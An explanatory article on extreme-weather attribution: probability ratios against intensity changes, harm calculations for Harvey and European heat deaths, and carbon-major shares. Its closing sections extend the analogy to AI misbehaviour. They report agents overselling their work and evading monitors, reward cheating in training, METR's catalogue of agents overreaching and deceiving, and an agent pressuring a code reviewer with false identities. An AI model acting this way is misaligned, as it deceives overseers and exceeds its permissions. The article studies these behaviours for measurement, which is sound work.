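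Friederike Otto, who co-founded World Weather Attribution, defends statements about probability by comparing them with the statement that smoking causes cancer, which also means that smoking greatly raises the chance of cancer. 文 (2026) reports this comparison in *美NASEM发布报告称“极端事件归因”科学领域快速发展*, drawing on coverage in the journal Science. It explains a raised chance well but magnitude less well, because a patient usually either has lung cancer or doesn't, while a heat wave can be a little cooler and still kill people.

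The Breakthrough Institute also says that likelihood wording is popular because it gives larger numbers. That may explain some headlines, but not the origin of the measure. Allen began with probability in 2003 because he was asking about liability for a flood.

Large numbers cause a problem when readers compare events, because PR also depends on how rare the event is. An earlier post on RealClimate (2012) shifts a normal distribution up by one standard deviation. A temperature two standard deviations above the old average then becomes 4.5 times as likely, and one five standard deviations above it becomes 90 times as likely. For temperatures at least that high, the factors are about 7 and 110. A place with a "110 times" headline may therefore have warmed no more than a place with a "7 times" headline.

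Giving both measures and naming the threshold meets the best arguments of both sides. "Climate change made heat this extreme 30 times as likely, and a heat wave this rare 1°C hotter" is accurate and still short. "Climate change made heat waves 30 times more likely" is wrong, because it seems to include ordinary heat waves.

### What the experiments tested

In *How does communication format impact heatwave concerns?*, Simpson, Adeyanju and colleagues at the University of British Columbia directly compared likelihood with temperature in a preregistered experiment with 885 participants in the United States. They asked how much worse a heat wave would have to be before people felt more concerned about it. Participants answered in one of three formats: how many times more likely it would be, how often it would occur in a given number of years, or how many degrees Fahrenheit hotter its peak would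 be.

*Communicating Climate Extremes Impacts to Mobilize Action*, a poster by the same team (Adeyanju, Simpson and colleagues), describes the two scenarios. One group of 442 considered a moderate heat wave, peaking at 103°F (39.5°C), with a return period of 10 years. The other 443 considered a severe one, peaking at 110°F (43.4°C), with a return period of 1,000 years.

When people answered in degrees, the heat wave had to become much worse before their concern rose. The threshold for greater concern was lowest when they answered in terms of likelihood, and the formats differed more for the severe heat wave. The abstract and the poster give the order of the formats but no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge how much the wording would matter in practice.

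The units may explain part of the result. Comparing "twice as likely" with "5°F hotter" requires a conversion, and people tend to answer with small round numbers in any unit. For a distribution with a scale of 1°C and a shape of −0.2, about 0.5°C of warming doubles the probability of a one-in-10-year heat wave, but only about 0.2°C doubles that of a one-in-1,000-year heat wave. Someone who answers "twice as likely" for both would therefore seem to have a very low temperature threshold for the more severe heat wave, even if they had no idea how small the temperature change was.

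Adeyanju and colleagues call likelihood "the most effective framing for inducing climate action", but their experiment measured when people said they would become more concerned, not whether they acted. Simpson and colleagues argue more carefully that likelihood or frequency figures would bring public concern closer to what scientists project. Their argument assumes that people who are shown temperatures are not concerned enough. Showing this requires a standard for the right amount of concern, which a comparison of formats can't supply.

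The second experiment is much larger but compares two versions of the same measure. Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather*, surveyed 10,813 adults in India, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and June 2024. They randomly assigned each person one of six short texts. One was about cheetahs, and another described heat waves and floods without mentioning climate change. The other four added a sentence saying that, according to scientists, climate change had made either heat waves or floods in 2023 "at least 200% more likely" or "at least 3 times more likely". The researchers treat the two phrases as equivalent, since an increase of 200% is a tripling.

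For the main measure, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much more likely climate change had made extreme weather in 2023. Before reading anything, 65% chose one of the top two answers. The four climate messages raised that share by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points compared with the text about cheetahs. The two percentage messages had the largest effects, at 0.14 standard deviations each. The text that described extreme weather without mentioning climate change had an effect of 0.06, so the description alone seems to account for a good part of the change.

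The percentage and "times" wordings did not differ significantly, either overall or in any one country, although an earlier American experiment by some of the same researchers had found a slight advantage for "400% more likely" over "5 times more likely". Other effects were small. The messages raised worry about climate change by at most 0.06 standard deviations and support for government action by at most 0.03, and only 3.2% of all participants clicked on a link to learn more.

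This experiment can't settle whether to report likelihood or intensity, since none of the messages gave a change in degrees. They also gave no event threshold, so they referred to heat waves and floods in general, which is the wording the Breakthrough Institute complains about. A person could also move from "somewhat" to "a lot" on the scale without knowing whether the likelihood had risen by a factor of 3 or 30.

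Neither study tested whether people understood the result. To test this, researchers could show people a report and ask how often such heat occurs now, how hot an equally rare heat wave would have been before, and whether some heat wave might have happened anyway. People could answer the last question wrongly after reading a wording that raises their concern, and a wording they understand perfectly could leave their concern unchanged. An organisation that wants to persuade people may have reason to choose the wording that raises concern, but it shouldn't cite an experiment on concern as evidence that the wording is clear.

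Participants in the British Columbia study estimated the peak of the moderate heat wave almost correctly, at 102°F, but estimated the severe one at 105°F, which was 5°F too low. People who misjudge how hot it was can't make much sense of "2°C hotter", so a report should also give the temperature itself.

For a PR of 3, "3 times as likely" is safer wording than either phrase in the experiment. Some readers take "3 times more likely" to mean four times as likely, and "200% more likely" can be mistaken for "twice as likely".

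### The National Academies' 2026 recommendations

In July 2026 the National Academies published a new assessment of event attribution, ten years after their first. Their announcement, *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026), mentions likelihood and intensity together as characteristics to compare between the two worlds and does not recommend one over the other. Smiley and colleagues, four of the committee's 14 members, also call the change in frequency and the change in the event itself "complementary".

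The committee's recommendations on reporting are more general. It wants researchers to agree on a common framework with best practices, apply several methods to the same event, and work with local experts on studies that meet their needs, including how to express the uncertainty. It also recommends that organisations that publish rapid analyses have them peer reviewed periodically. In *National Academies of Science, Engineering, and Medicine Attributes Extreme Weather*, a condensed version of the report by VX News, the committee also argues that treating uncertainty consistently would make studies easier to compare.

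Such consistency would greatly help with return periods, which news reports often repeat as if they were exact. 文 mentions a comparison of studies of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heat wave in which, by some methods, it was a one-in-1,000-year event and, by others, similar heat could return about every 50 years. The committee's confidence in results also varies by type of event, from highest for extreme heat and cold and large-scale heavy rain to lowest for small, brief events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes. A PR of 3 is therefore usually better supported for a heat wave than for a hailstorm, and the report should make this clear.

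### A checklist for reporting an event

These items are enough for a reader to reconstruct the comparison, and they usually fit into a short paragraph.

1. Event threshold: give the variable, its value, the area and the number of days, and the season if the analysis covers only part of the year. Write "June days at least this hot", not "heat waves".
2. Return period: say how often such an event occurs in the present climate, with a range. "Ten times as likely" could mean a rise from once in 1,000 years to once in 100, or from once in 50 years to once in 5.
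3. Baseline: name the year or climate of the comparison, and use the same one for both measures. If the study holds the weather pattern fixed, say so.
4. Both measures: give PR as "times as likely" and ΔI in the units of the event. Keep ΔI apart from the anomaly.
5. Both uncertainty ranges: give one for PR and one for ΔI, and say whether they are 95% ranges or narrower ones. If the range for PR runs from 2 to 50, "at least twice as likely" is a better headline than the best estimate.
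6. Infinite PR: report the lower bound, as "at least 150 times as likely", together with ΔI. If the lower bound is infinite too, report ΔI and say that the fitted distribution gives such an event no chance in the baseline climate.

Even when PR is infinite, "impossible" is too strong, because the limit is a property of the fitted curve. *Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (2024) examines heat that exceeded limits estimated in advance, and warns that future events may do the same. "Virtually impossible" is better, but readers can't tell whether it means once in 1,000 years or once in a million. A number, such as "less than once in 10,000 years", is clearer if the analysis supports one.

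World Weather Attribution's summary for June 2026 satisfies most of the list, because it gives both measures for two named years and restricts the strongest claim to June. It lacks a return period and uncertainty ranges. The group's study of the Pacific Northwest in 2021 has everything that the list requires, and its result could be written like this:

"On the hottest day, the temperature averaged over an area including Portland, Seattle and Vancouver reached 39.7°C. In today's climate, heat like this occurs about once in 1,000 years, though it could be as often as once in 100. Such heat is at least 150 times as likely as in a preindustrial climate, and a heat wave this rare is about 2.0°C hotter than an equally rare one would have been then (95% range 1.2 to 2.8°C)."

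## Attributing deaths and damage

Hurricane Harvey did about $90 billion of damage in 2017. One published estimate, which uses frequency attribution, puts climate change's share at $67 billion, while another, which uses intensity attribution, puts it at $13 billion. The climate scientist Michael Wehner co-wrote both, and both use the same studies of Harvey's rainfall.

Frequency attribution gives a ratio and intensity attribution gives a difference in degrees or millimetres, so a report can include both without contradiction. But when researchers convert the two results into deaths or money, they get competing answers in the same unit.

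### Two ways to calculate attributable harm

The frequency calculation multiplies the harm that occurred, H, by the fraction of attributable risk:

attributable harm = H × FAR.

The idea comes from Allen's 2003 commentary on liability. In a passage quoted in The Breakthrough Institute's *Turning Down the Temperature on Extreme Claims About Extreme Weather*, Allen reasons that if emissions have made a flood ten times as likely and it occurs, 90% of the damage is attributable to the emissions.

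The intensity calculation needs a damage function, D, which gives the harm for any magnitude of the event. If x is the magnitude that occurred,

attributable harm = D(x) − D(x − ΔI).

The number of heat wave deaths attributed to climate change is the number at the actual temperature minus the number at the temperature without the warming. Researchers can also estimate deaths across entire simulations with and without climate change, and compare death tolls with the same return period. Perkins-Kirkpatrick, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *On the attribution of the impacts of extreme weather events*, give the example of a heat wave that kills 200 people and has a return period of 50 years. If the one-in-50-year heat wave would have killed 100 people without climate change, climate change is responsible for the other 100 deaths.

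The frequency calculation can give a very different number for the same heat wave. If a toll of 200 would have occurred only once in 500 years without climate change, PR is 10 and FAR is 0.9, so the calculation attributes 180 of the 200 deaths to climate change.

For the Russian heat wave, the share of the heat due to warming depended on the baseline used to measure the anomaly. Deaths and financial losses have a natural zero, so calculating a share of them does not require choosing such a baseline.

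### London's heat and New Zealand's rain

Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues did both calculations for two past events. The first was the heat in London on 26 July 2006, when the mean temperature was 26.6°C and heat killed about 60 people, more than on any other day of that summer. They took temperatures from 100 simulations with human influence on the climate and 100 without, and converted them into daily deaths using a published statistical model of heat deaths in London. They compared the deadliest day of June and July in each simulation.

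The second event was the rain that the remains of Cyclone Debbie brought to New Zealand's North Island on 4 April 2017. The harm was the estimated NZ$7.39 million that the Earthquake Commission, the country's public insurer, paid for damage to homes. This is a small part of the NZ$91 million total insured loss, because the commission pays mostly for landslips and most of the loss came from flooded property.

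| | London, 26 July 2006 | New Zealand, 4 April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | About 60 deaths | NZ$7.39 million |
| Return period of this harm today | 4 years | 1.35 years |
| Equally rare harm without human influence | 50 deaths | NZ$6.9 million |
| Share of the harm by intensity | 17% | 7% |
| FAR | 37 to 50% | 16 to 41% |

For London, the intensity calculation attributes 10 deaths to climate change, with a range of 1 to 19. Multiplying the 60 deaths by FAR would give 22 to 30. For New Zealand, the intensity calculation attributes NZ$490,000 to climate change, while FAR would give NZ$1.2 million to NZ$3 million.

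FAR instead measures a share of days, and here it means that 37 to 50% of days with at least 60 heat deaths would have had fewer than 60 without human influence. Many of those days would still have had 40 or 50 deaths. This share of days is easy to mistake for a share of deaths, and Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues do so when they write that 37 to 50% "of deaths" are attributable on such days.

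Strictly speaking, the 17% compares two equally rare days, one from each world, although they describe it as the result for the event itself. It therefore has the same limitation as any unconditional ΔI.

The FAR for the harm can also differ from the FAR for the weather. For London, the FAR for a day of at least 26.6°C is 46 to 67%, which is higher than the FAR for deaths. The difference probably arises because the statistical model also counts the effect of the preceding days' heat. Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues take it as a sign that deaths do not rise linearly with temperature, but a nonlinear relationship alone can't explain it. If deaths depended only on the day's temperature and always rose with it, the same days would pass both thresholds and the two FARs would be equal.

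In New Zealand, the FAR for the rain is between 1 and 89%. The island's average rainfall that day was the highest in 18 years, but payouts of this size occur in most years, probably because much of the rain fell where few people live. Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues recommend attributing the harm separately, since the result for the weather does not apply to it.

Earlier work on the 2003 European heat wave multiplied deaths by FAR. In *NASEM EEA IMPACTS WORKSHOP*, a set of slides for the National Academies, Perkins-Kirkpatrick reworks one result from that work. Heat that kills at least 34 people per 100,000 has a FAR of 0.7. A toll that high has a return period of 70 years today. Without climate change, the toll with the same return period is 30 per 100,000. The intensity calculation therefore attributes 4 of the 34 deaths, or 12%, to climate change, whereas multiplying by FAR would attribute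 70%.

### Harm below the threshold

In *When the fraction of attributable risk does not inform the impact*, Brown (2023) explains why the frequency calculation usually gives the larger number. Multiplying harm by FAR treats an event below the threshold as if it did no harm. This is reasonable for something like getting cancer, but a heat wave just below the threshold kills almost as many people as one just above it.

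Brown makes the same argument for general readers in an essay for the Breakthrough Institute. The essay's example is a place where warming has added 3°F to every heat wave. Four heat waves now reach a threshold of 105°F, and only two would have without the warming. PR is 2 and FAR is 0.5, so the frequency calculation attributes half the harm to warming.

To see when this is right, suppose that the four heat waves peak at 106, 107, 109 and 110°F. Without the warming they would have peaked at 103, 104, 106 and 107°F. FAR is 50% in every row of this table, but the share of deaths due to the warming depends on the damage function:

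| Damage function | Deaths today | Deaths without warming | Share due to warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths for each degree above 90°F | 720 | 600 | 17% |
| 100 deaths if the peak reaches 105°F, otherwise none | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 10 deaths for each degree above 105°F | 120 | 30 | 75% |

The first row is Brown's case. Without the warming, two of the heat waves would have fallen below the threshold but still killed a total of 270 people. The frequency calculation leaves out those deaths and attributes 360 deaths to the warming instead of 120.

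In the third row, the frequency calculation understates the harm due to warming. Harm begins only at the threshold, so the first error disappears. But the two heat waves that would have passed 105°F anyway are now 3°F hotter and kill more people, and FAR also leaves out those extra deaths. Brown is right that FAR overstates the harm due to warming when much of the harm occurs below the threshold. This is usual because researchers normally set the threshold at the magnitude of a very extreme event, and milder events do harm too. But FAR does not always overstate the harm, as the third row shows.

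Brown suggests comparing the average harm in the two climates, counting events of every magnitude. If X₁ is the magnitude of events in the factual world and X₀ the magnitude in the counterfactual world, the attributable harm is

E[D(X₁)] − E[D(X₀)],

where E stands for the average over all possible years. This works for any damage function, including all three in the table.

### When something breaks

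FAR gives the right share in the middle row of the table, where all the harm occurs at the threshold and exceeding it by more makes no difference. A levee comes close to this. Suppose a flood that overtops it does $1 billion of damage and a lower flood does none. If climate change has raised the yearly chance of overtopping from 0.25% to 1%, the average loss has risen from $2.5 million a year to $10 million. Three quarters of today's average loss is then due to climate change, which matches the FAR of 0.75.

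Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this "system breaking" and give the example of a health service. Hospitals can cope with a certain number of heat deaths and emergencies a day, but beyond that number they may no longer be able to treat other patients properly, as many countries feared during the COVID-19 pandemic. A health ministry that knows this number should use frequency attribution to find out how much more often demand will reach it.

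Allen's comparison with insurance also works in this case if the policy pays a fixed sum whenever a flood passes a set level. But an ordinary policy also pays for smaller floods. Its premium depends on the average loss, and calculating that requires a damage function.

Even for a levee, FAR is an average over many floods. In any one flood, climate change accounts for all of the damage or none of it. Suppose warming raised the water by 10 cm. If the flood rose 5 cm above the levee, it would have stayed below the top without warming, so the whole $1 billion is attributable. If it rose 30 cm above, it would have overtopped the levee anyway, so none of the damage is attributable. FAR is useful when nobody knows whether the flood would have overtopped the levee without warming, or when the question is about all such floods over many years.

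Few real systems are this simple. A hospital may reach a breaking point at a certain temperature, but heat also kills people at lower temperatures. Researchers can represent both effects with a damage function that is a curve with a jump at the breaking point, then calculate the average harm in each climate.

### Two estimates for Hurricane Harvey

The $67 billion estimate comes from *The economic costs of Hurricane Harvey attributable to climate change* (Frame, Wehner and colleagues, 2020). They averaged the best estimates of PR from two studies of Harvey's rainfall over a large region, 3 and 5, to get 4, which gives a FAR of 0.75. They also averaged two damage estimates, $85 billion from two reinsurance companies and $95 billion from a disaster database, to get $90 billion. Multiplying this by 0.75 gives about $67 billion, with a likely range of $30 billion to $72 billion.

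Wehner and Sampson (2021), in *Attributable human-induced changes in the magnitude of flooding*, simulated the flood. Their model divides greater Houston into squares 30 metres wide and calculates where the water goes. They ran it once with the rain that fell and once with the rain reduced everywhere by the share that earlier studies had attributed to climate change, then compared the flooded areas. They counted only water deeper than 20 cm, roughly the depth at which homes start to be damaged.

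The best estimate is that climate change increased the rain by 19%, which increased the flooded area by 14%. Wehner and Sampson assumed that property was spread evenly over the flooded area and that deeper water did no more damage than shallow water, so they attributed 14% of the $90 billion in damage, or $13 billion, to climate change. But the 14% seems to be relative to the smaller flood that would have happened without climate change, as their figures for the volume of water are. If so, the extra area is 12% of the actual flood, and the attributable damage is $11 billion.

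They also compared the two calculations for different estimates of the extra rain:

| Increase in rain | Increase in flooded area | Damage by flooded area | Damage by FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (a lower bound) | 5% | $5 billion | $37 billion |
| 19% (best estimate) | 14% | $13 billion | $67 billion |
| 24% | 18% | $16 billion | $72 billion |
| 38% (an upper bound) | 29% | $26 billion | $79 billion |

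The highest figure by flooded area is lower than the lowest figure by FAR, so uncertainty about the rain can't explain the difference.

It also affects the policy conclusion. Frame and colleagues compared their result with DICE, an economic model that implies about $21 billion of climate damage a year in the United States. They found it striking that a single storm would cost three times as much. At $13 billion, the storm costs less than the model's yearly total, but Wehner and Sampson still consider that too high for one storm to be consistent with such models.

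### How the users of FAR defend it

Frame and colleagues accept that in principle one should use damage functions to calculate the damage to each type of property with and without climate change, and then subtract. They used FAR instead because their loss data were not broken down by type of property, and they give two reasons for thinking this acceptable.

Their first reason is that flood damage rises roughly linearly with depth, up to 2 or 3 metres, and most of Houston's floodwater was shallower than that. But this relationship supports the intensity calculation. If damage is proportional to the amount of water, and climate change increased the water by 19%, then climate change accounts for 0.19/1.19, or 16%, of the damage. That is about $14 billion, which is close to Wehner and Sampson's figure and far from $67 billion.

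The second reason is an argument by Kharin and colleagues that PR is a lower limit for the relative increase in expected losses from extremes, provided that an event of a given magnitude does at least as much harm in a warmer world. This is true of losses from events that pass the threshold. In the first row of the heat wave table, deaths from heat waves of at least 105°F rise from 330 to 720, a factor of 2.2, more than the PR of 2. But deaths from all four heat waves rise only from 600 to 720. The argument leaves out the deaths that the two milder heat waves would have caused without the warming, so it doesn't answer Brown's objection.

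Wehner and Sampson think their result and the earlier one are consistent if each is worded correctly. Climate change quadrupled the probability of a $90 billion hurricane loss in Texas, and it increased the cost of this hurricane by about $13 billion. In *Drawing the Causal Chain*, a guide for judges, Wehner (2023) gives both statements and no longer multiplies the damage by FAR. However, the quadrupling is a result for the rain, and it applies to the loss only if every storm with that much rain does about $90 billion of damage and no storm with less rain does.

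The economist Ilan Noy, who helped produce the $67 billion estimate, later wrote in slides for the National Academies, *Extreme Event Impact Attribution (EEIA) Workshop* (2025), that frequency measures can be used to attribute harm only when there are many similar events, and that intensity measures depend on damage functions.

The first half of this is a real concession, since Harvey was a single, very unusual storm. Having many similar events does solve one problem. If 100 floods pass the threshold and FAR is 0.75, about 75 would have fallen short without climate change, and it no longer matters which 75. But those 75 would still have happened as smaller floods. Unless the smaller floods would have done no harm, multiplying the total damage by 0.75 overstates climate change's share, however many floods there are.

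### How far to trust a damage function

The second half of Noy's point, about damage functions, is harder to answer. Noy says that a damage function for cyclones should use rainfall instead of wind, and that one for floods should include the water's speed as well as its depth. Noy doubts that robust damage functions exist even for heat waves, and asks whether a universal one is plausible.

Estimates for Harvey depend heavily on the function. Wehner reports that researchers combined the simulated floods with maps of actual homes and found that 32% of the flooded homes in Harris County, which includes most of Houston, would have stayed dry without climate change. This is more than twice the 14% for flooded area, because homes are not spread evenly. Applying 32% to the whole $90 billion would give $29 billion. That is probably too high, since the homes that flooded only because of the extra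 rain tended to be at the edge of the flood, in shallow water. But the extra rain also deepened the water in homes that would have flooded anyway, and neither percentage includes that effect.

For an individual house, the damage function is close to a step, because water either comes in or stays out. The simulation shows whether each house would have flooded without climate change, which FAR can't show for a single owner. The model correctly flooded 78% of the places that were actually wet, but its high-water marks were about a metre too low on average, which limits its precision.

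For deaths, the definition of the harm can matter more than the shape of the curve. In the slides, Perkins-Kirkpatrick describes a study of the 2009 heat wave in south-eastern Australia, for which an all-cause count gives 374 deaths and a count of deaths related specifically to extreme heat gives 31. A share calculated for the 31 deaths can't simply be applied to the 374.

The damage function must also represent the same society in both worlds. Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues assume that climate change affects the harm only through the weather. But people may also respond to climate change by installing air conditioning, governments by issuing better heat warnings, and insurers by covering less. Noy treats the calculation as a thought experiment and thinks the easiest assumption to defend is that only the climate differs. The result is then the harm that the extra heat or rain did to today's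 population. It doesn't describe the harm in a world that never warmed, where people might have prepared for less heat.

These problems aren't a reason to prefer FAR, because it also implies a damage function, which is a step at the event threshold. Someone who doubts every available damage function can report PR and ΔI for the weather and leave the harm unattributed, or calculate the harm with several functions and report the range.

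### Heat deaths in Europe in summer 2026

The summer of 2026 was the hottest on record in western Europe. In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues estimated that heat killed 50,391 people from June to August in 854 cities that are home to almost 173 million people. They attributed 32,619 of these deaths, or 65%, to human-caused warming, with a 95% range of 53 to 73%.

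They used the intensity calculation, even though 65% looks like a typical FAR. For each city and age group, they had a curve relating daily temperature to the risk of death. They applied these curves to the actual temperatures of summer 2026, then to the same temperatures with the warming removed. The difference between the two death totals is 32,619. Across Europe as a whole, the warming they removed is about 2.5°C.

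The share is much higher than the 17% for London in 2006, partly because Barnes and colleagues counted every hot day of the summer. Suppose heat deaths in a city begin at a daily mean of 20°C and rise linearly from there. On a day at 22°C, removing 2.5°C of warming prevents all the heat deaths. At 24°C it prevents 2.5/4, or 63%, and at 30°C only 25%. A summer usually has far more moderately hot days than extreme ones, and warming can account for most of the deaths on the moderate ones. Real curves tend to steepen as temperatures rise, which raises the shares for the hottest days.

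Barnes and colleagues found this pattern. Almost a third of the deaths occurred between 17 June and 1 July, in the most intense heat of the summer, and 57% of those deaths were attributable to warming. That heat would have been dangerous even in a preindustrial climate. The highest attributable shares, around 80%, were in Estonia, Bulgaria and Finland, which had fairly cool summers. Without warming, their cities would hardly have reached the temperatures at which people start to die from heat.

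FAR usually behaves in the opposite way, because PR tends to be higher for rarer heat events. For the hottest June days of 2026, the tenfold increase in probability since 2003 alone gives a FAR of 0.9, and the comparison with 1976 gives a FAR of almost 1. Multiplying the deaths of late June by FAR would therefore attribute nearly all of them to climate change, instead of 57%. The two calculations differ most for the most extreme heat, which is also when people are most likely to ask how many deaths climate change caused.

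The figure of 50,391 deaths is a statistical estimate, not a count of death certificates. According to *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves* (Beament, 2026), the same modelling has previously given results consistent with official figures. It gives 28,000 deaths for 2003 and 29,000 for 2022. *Near-real-time attribution of mortality to extreme heat* (Barnes, Konstantinoudis and colleagues, 2026) estimated 24,404 deaths in the same number of cities in summer 2025 and attributed almost 70% of them to climate change. The share attributed to climate change was slightly lower in 2026, although the number of deaths was twice as high.

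Barnes and colleagues report that the share hardly changes with older population figures but probably depends on how they removed the warming. They shifted temperatures by a fixed amount for each month, so if warming has also changed how much temperatures vary from day to day, the number of attributable deaths would be different.

### What share belongs to a single producer?

A court may want to know how much of the harm comes from one company's emissions. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) covers 213 heat waves from 2000 to 2023 and the 180 largest producers of fossil fuels and cement, known as carbon majors. These include companies such as ExxonMobil and state producers such as the former Soviet Union. Each producer's emissions include those from customers burning its fuel.

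The study used World Weather Attribution's method to relate each heat wave to the global mean temperature. It then used a simple climate model to estimate how much of the global warming came from each producer. Of the 1.30°C of warming by 2023, the 180 producers together account for 0.67°C, and the 14 largest for 0.33°C. Finally, the study calculated how each producer's contribution affected each heat wave.

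Each producer's effect on intensity is small, but the effects on frequency are very large. No producer added more than 0.18°C to any of the heat waves. Yet the emissions of the former Soviet Union, the largest producer, made 53 of them at least 10,000 times as likely as in a preindustrial climate. The emissions of Elgaugol, the smallest of the 180 producers, did the same for 16. Tandon (2025), in *Study links world's top oil and gas firms*, reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made 51 heat waves at least 10,000 times as likely and made the 213 heat waves an average of 0.04°C hotter.

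A few hundredths of a degree can have this effect only because the preindustrial probability was almost zero. Take the earlier example of a one-in-100-year heat wave that would lie just beyond the upper limit of the climate without 2°C of warming (scale 1°C, shape −0.2), and suppose that one producer is responsible for 0.04°C of the 2°C:

| Question | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the added heat comes from this producer? | 0.04°C of 2°C | 2% |
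| What if its emissions were removed from today's climate? | The yearly chance falls from 1% to 0.90% | FAR of about 10% |
| What if its emissions were the only ones? | The yearly chance rises from zero to about one in 90 billion | FAR of 100% |

Wehner notes that the last two questions had different answers in the first study of this kind, which divided responsibility for a heat wave in Argentina among regions of the world. In the example, the producer's emissions alone make the heat wave possible, but it might happen only once in 90 billion years. Removing them from today's climate makes the heat wave about a tenth less likely.

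Quilcaille and colleagues found that one producer's emissions would have been enough to make between 16 and 53 of the heat waves possible, and that everyone else's emissions would have been enough as well. In *Big Temps, Big Storms, and Climate Change*, Phillips (2026) writes that these heat waves would not have occurred without the emissions of these producers, but for any single producer this does not follow from the result.

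As with other causes, the producers' FARs can add up to far more than 1. Climate change as a whole made 55 of the 213 heat waves at least 10,000 times as likely. The former Soviet Union alone did so for 53, and Saudi Aramco alone for 51. If a court multiplied the damage from one of these heat waves by each producer's FAR, it could charge dozens of producers nearly the full amount each. The count of 55 is very uncertain, with a 95% range of 7 to 158.

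Intensity is much easier to divide up. For the heat waves of 2010 to 2019, the median increase since preindustrial times was 1.68°C. The 14 largest producers contributed 0.47°C (28%) and the other 166 contributed 0.38°C (22%). The remaining half came from other sources, including farming, land use and fossil fuels that the database doesn't cover.

Quilcaille and colleagues note that multiplying harm by FAR could give a producer's share of it, but warn that this ignores how harm depends on people's exposure and vulnerability. They suggest extending their work to deaths and economic damage. The figures above allow a very rough estimate for Saudi Aramco. Its emissions account for 0.04°C, or 2.4%, of the 1.7°C by which climate change intensified the average heat wave in the study. If the same share held for the European summer of 2026, the company's emissions would account for about 770 of the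 32,619 attributable deaths. This assumes that the company's share of the deaths equals its share of the added heat, which is only approximately true when deaths don't rise linearly with temperature.

A small share of the warming can still cause great harm, because the same emissions affect every heat wave in the world. Phillips cites an estimate that Chevron's emissions alone caused between $791 billion and $3.6 trillion in heat-related losses over 31 years.

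## Setting up the comparison for an AI failure

Researchers can measure a heat wave's magnitude in degrees and count heat waves per year, and the obvious comparison is the climate without emissions. AI misbehaviour has no such ready-made measures or comparison. To estimate how much more often a new model misbehaves, or how much worse its misbehaviour is, researchers must first choose a class of failure, a severity scale, a unit of exposure and a counterfactual.

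No published study appears to report both measures for an AI failure. Developers and institutes publish many rates and some severity grades, but rarely for the same cases. Applying frequency and intensity attribution to AI is therefore an analogy with weather, not an established method, and it uses published figures in a way their authors didn't intend.

The definitions carry over to AI failures if we count runs, where a run is one attempt by the system at one task. The exceedance probability is the share of runs in which the system fails at or above a given severity. PR is that share for the new model divided by the share for the counterfactual. The return period is a number of runs, and the return level is the severity that the system reaches or exceeds, on average, once in that many runs.

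### Which failures count

"Misbehaviour" is too vague a category to count. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* narrows it to two patterns, which the researchers found by reading individual sessions of AI coding agents. In "overselling", the agent makes its work look more complete or better checked than it is. In "monitor evasion", it weakens the oversight or review of its work. After identifying these patterns, the researchers built a language model judge to score every transcript against a rubric.

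Definitions differ on whether the system has to know that it is doing something wrong. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says a model cheats if it takes a shortcut to its goal that is outside the scope of the task or against the rules, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, a nonprofit that also tests models, includes only agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions. An agent that breaks a rule because it misread it can therefore meet AISI's definition but be left out of METR's catalogue.

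The frequency of an AI failure also depends on whether attempts count. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that during training, Mythos 5.1 tried to get answers from outside the task's own materials in roughly 20% of episodes, but successfully cheated and earned a reward for it in only about 0.06%. The first figure is more than 300 times the second, although they may come from different sets of tasks.

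### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR began its catalogue for a report on the risks of the most capable models in February and March 2026, and adds new incidents as it finds them. It grades each of the 44 incidents on overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its task allowed, and on deception, which is what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions.

Each axis has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists people who are actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then places each incident within its tier. The model scores overreach by how hard it would have been for a human to do the same thing, and deception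 by how hard it would have been to discover reliably.

In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents.

Seven of the incidents come from the system card of Opus 4.7, the model used as the grader, and Anthropic implies that this model grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that a Claude model wrote them. Such leniency could distort the order within a tier.

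A bigger problem for attribution is that the catalogue has no denominator. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing those that seemed most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 cases of successful cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, and companies shared the last two anonymously. The catalogue includes 13 incidents from the system card of Claude Mythos Preview and 7 from that of Opus 4.7. This doesn't mean that Mythos Preview misbehaves twice as often, because it may have done more work, or Anthropic may have described more of its incidents in detail. METR also can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. The catalogue therefore shows how severe known misbehaviour has been, but not how often each tier of severity occurs.

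### Grading the harm instead

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a severity scale based on harm. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 items for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. Severity is one of the seven, and the choices are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". An incident is an event in which an AI system led to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or damage to property, while a hazard is one in which it could plausibly have done so.

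The two scales can rate the same event differently. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents had access to the open internet and some took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused. An agent that deceives a human reviewer would presumably rank high on METR's deception axis. On the OECD's scale, the same event is at most a serious hazard, because AISI found no resulting harm.

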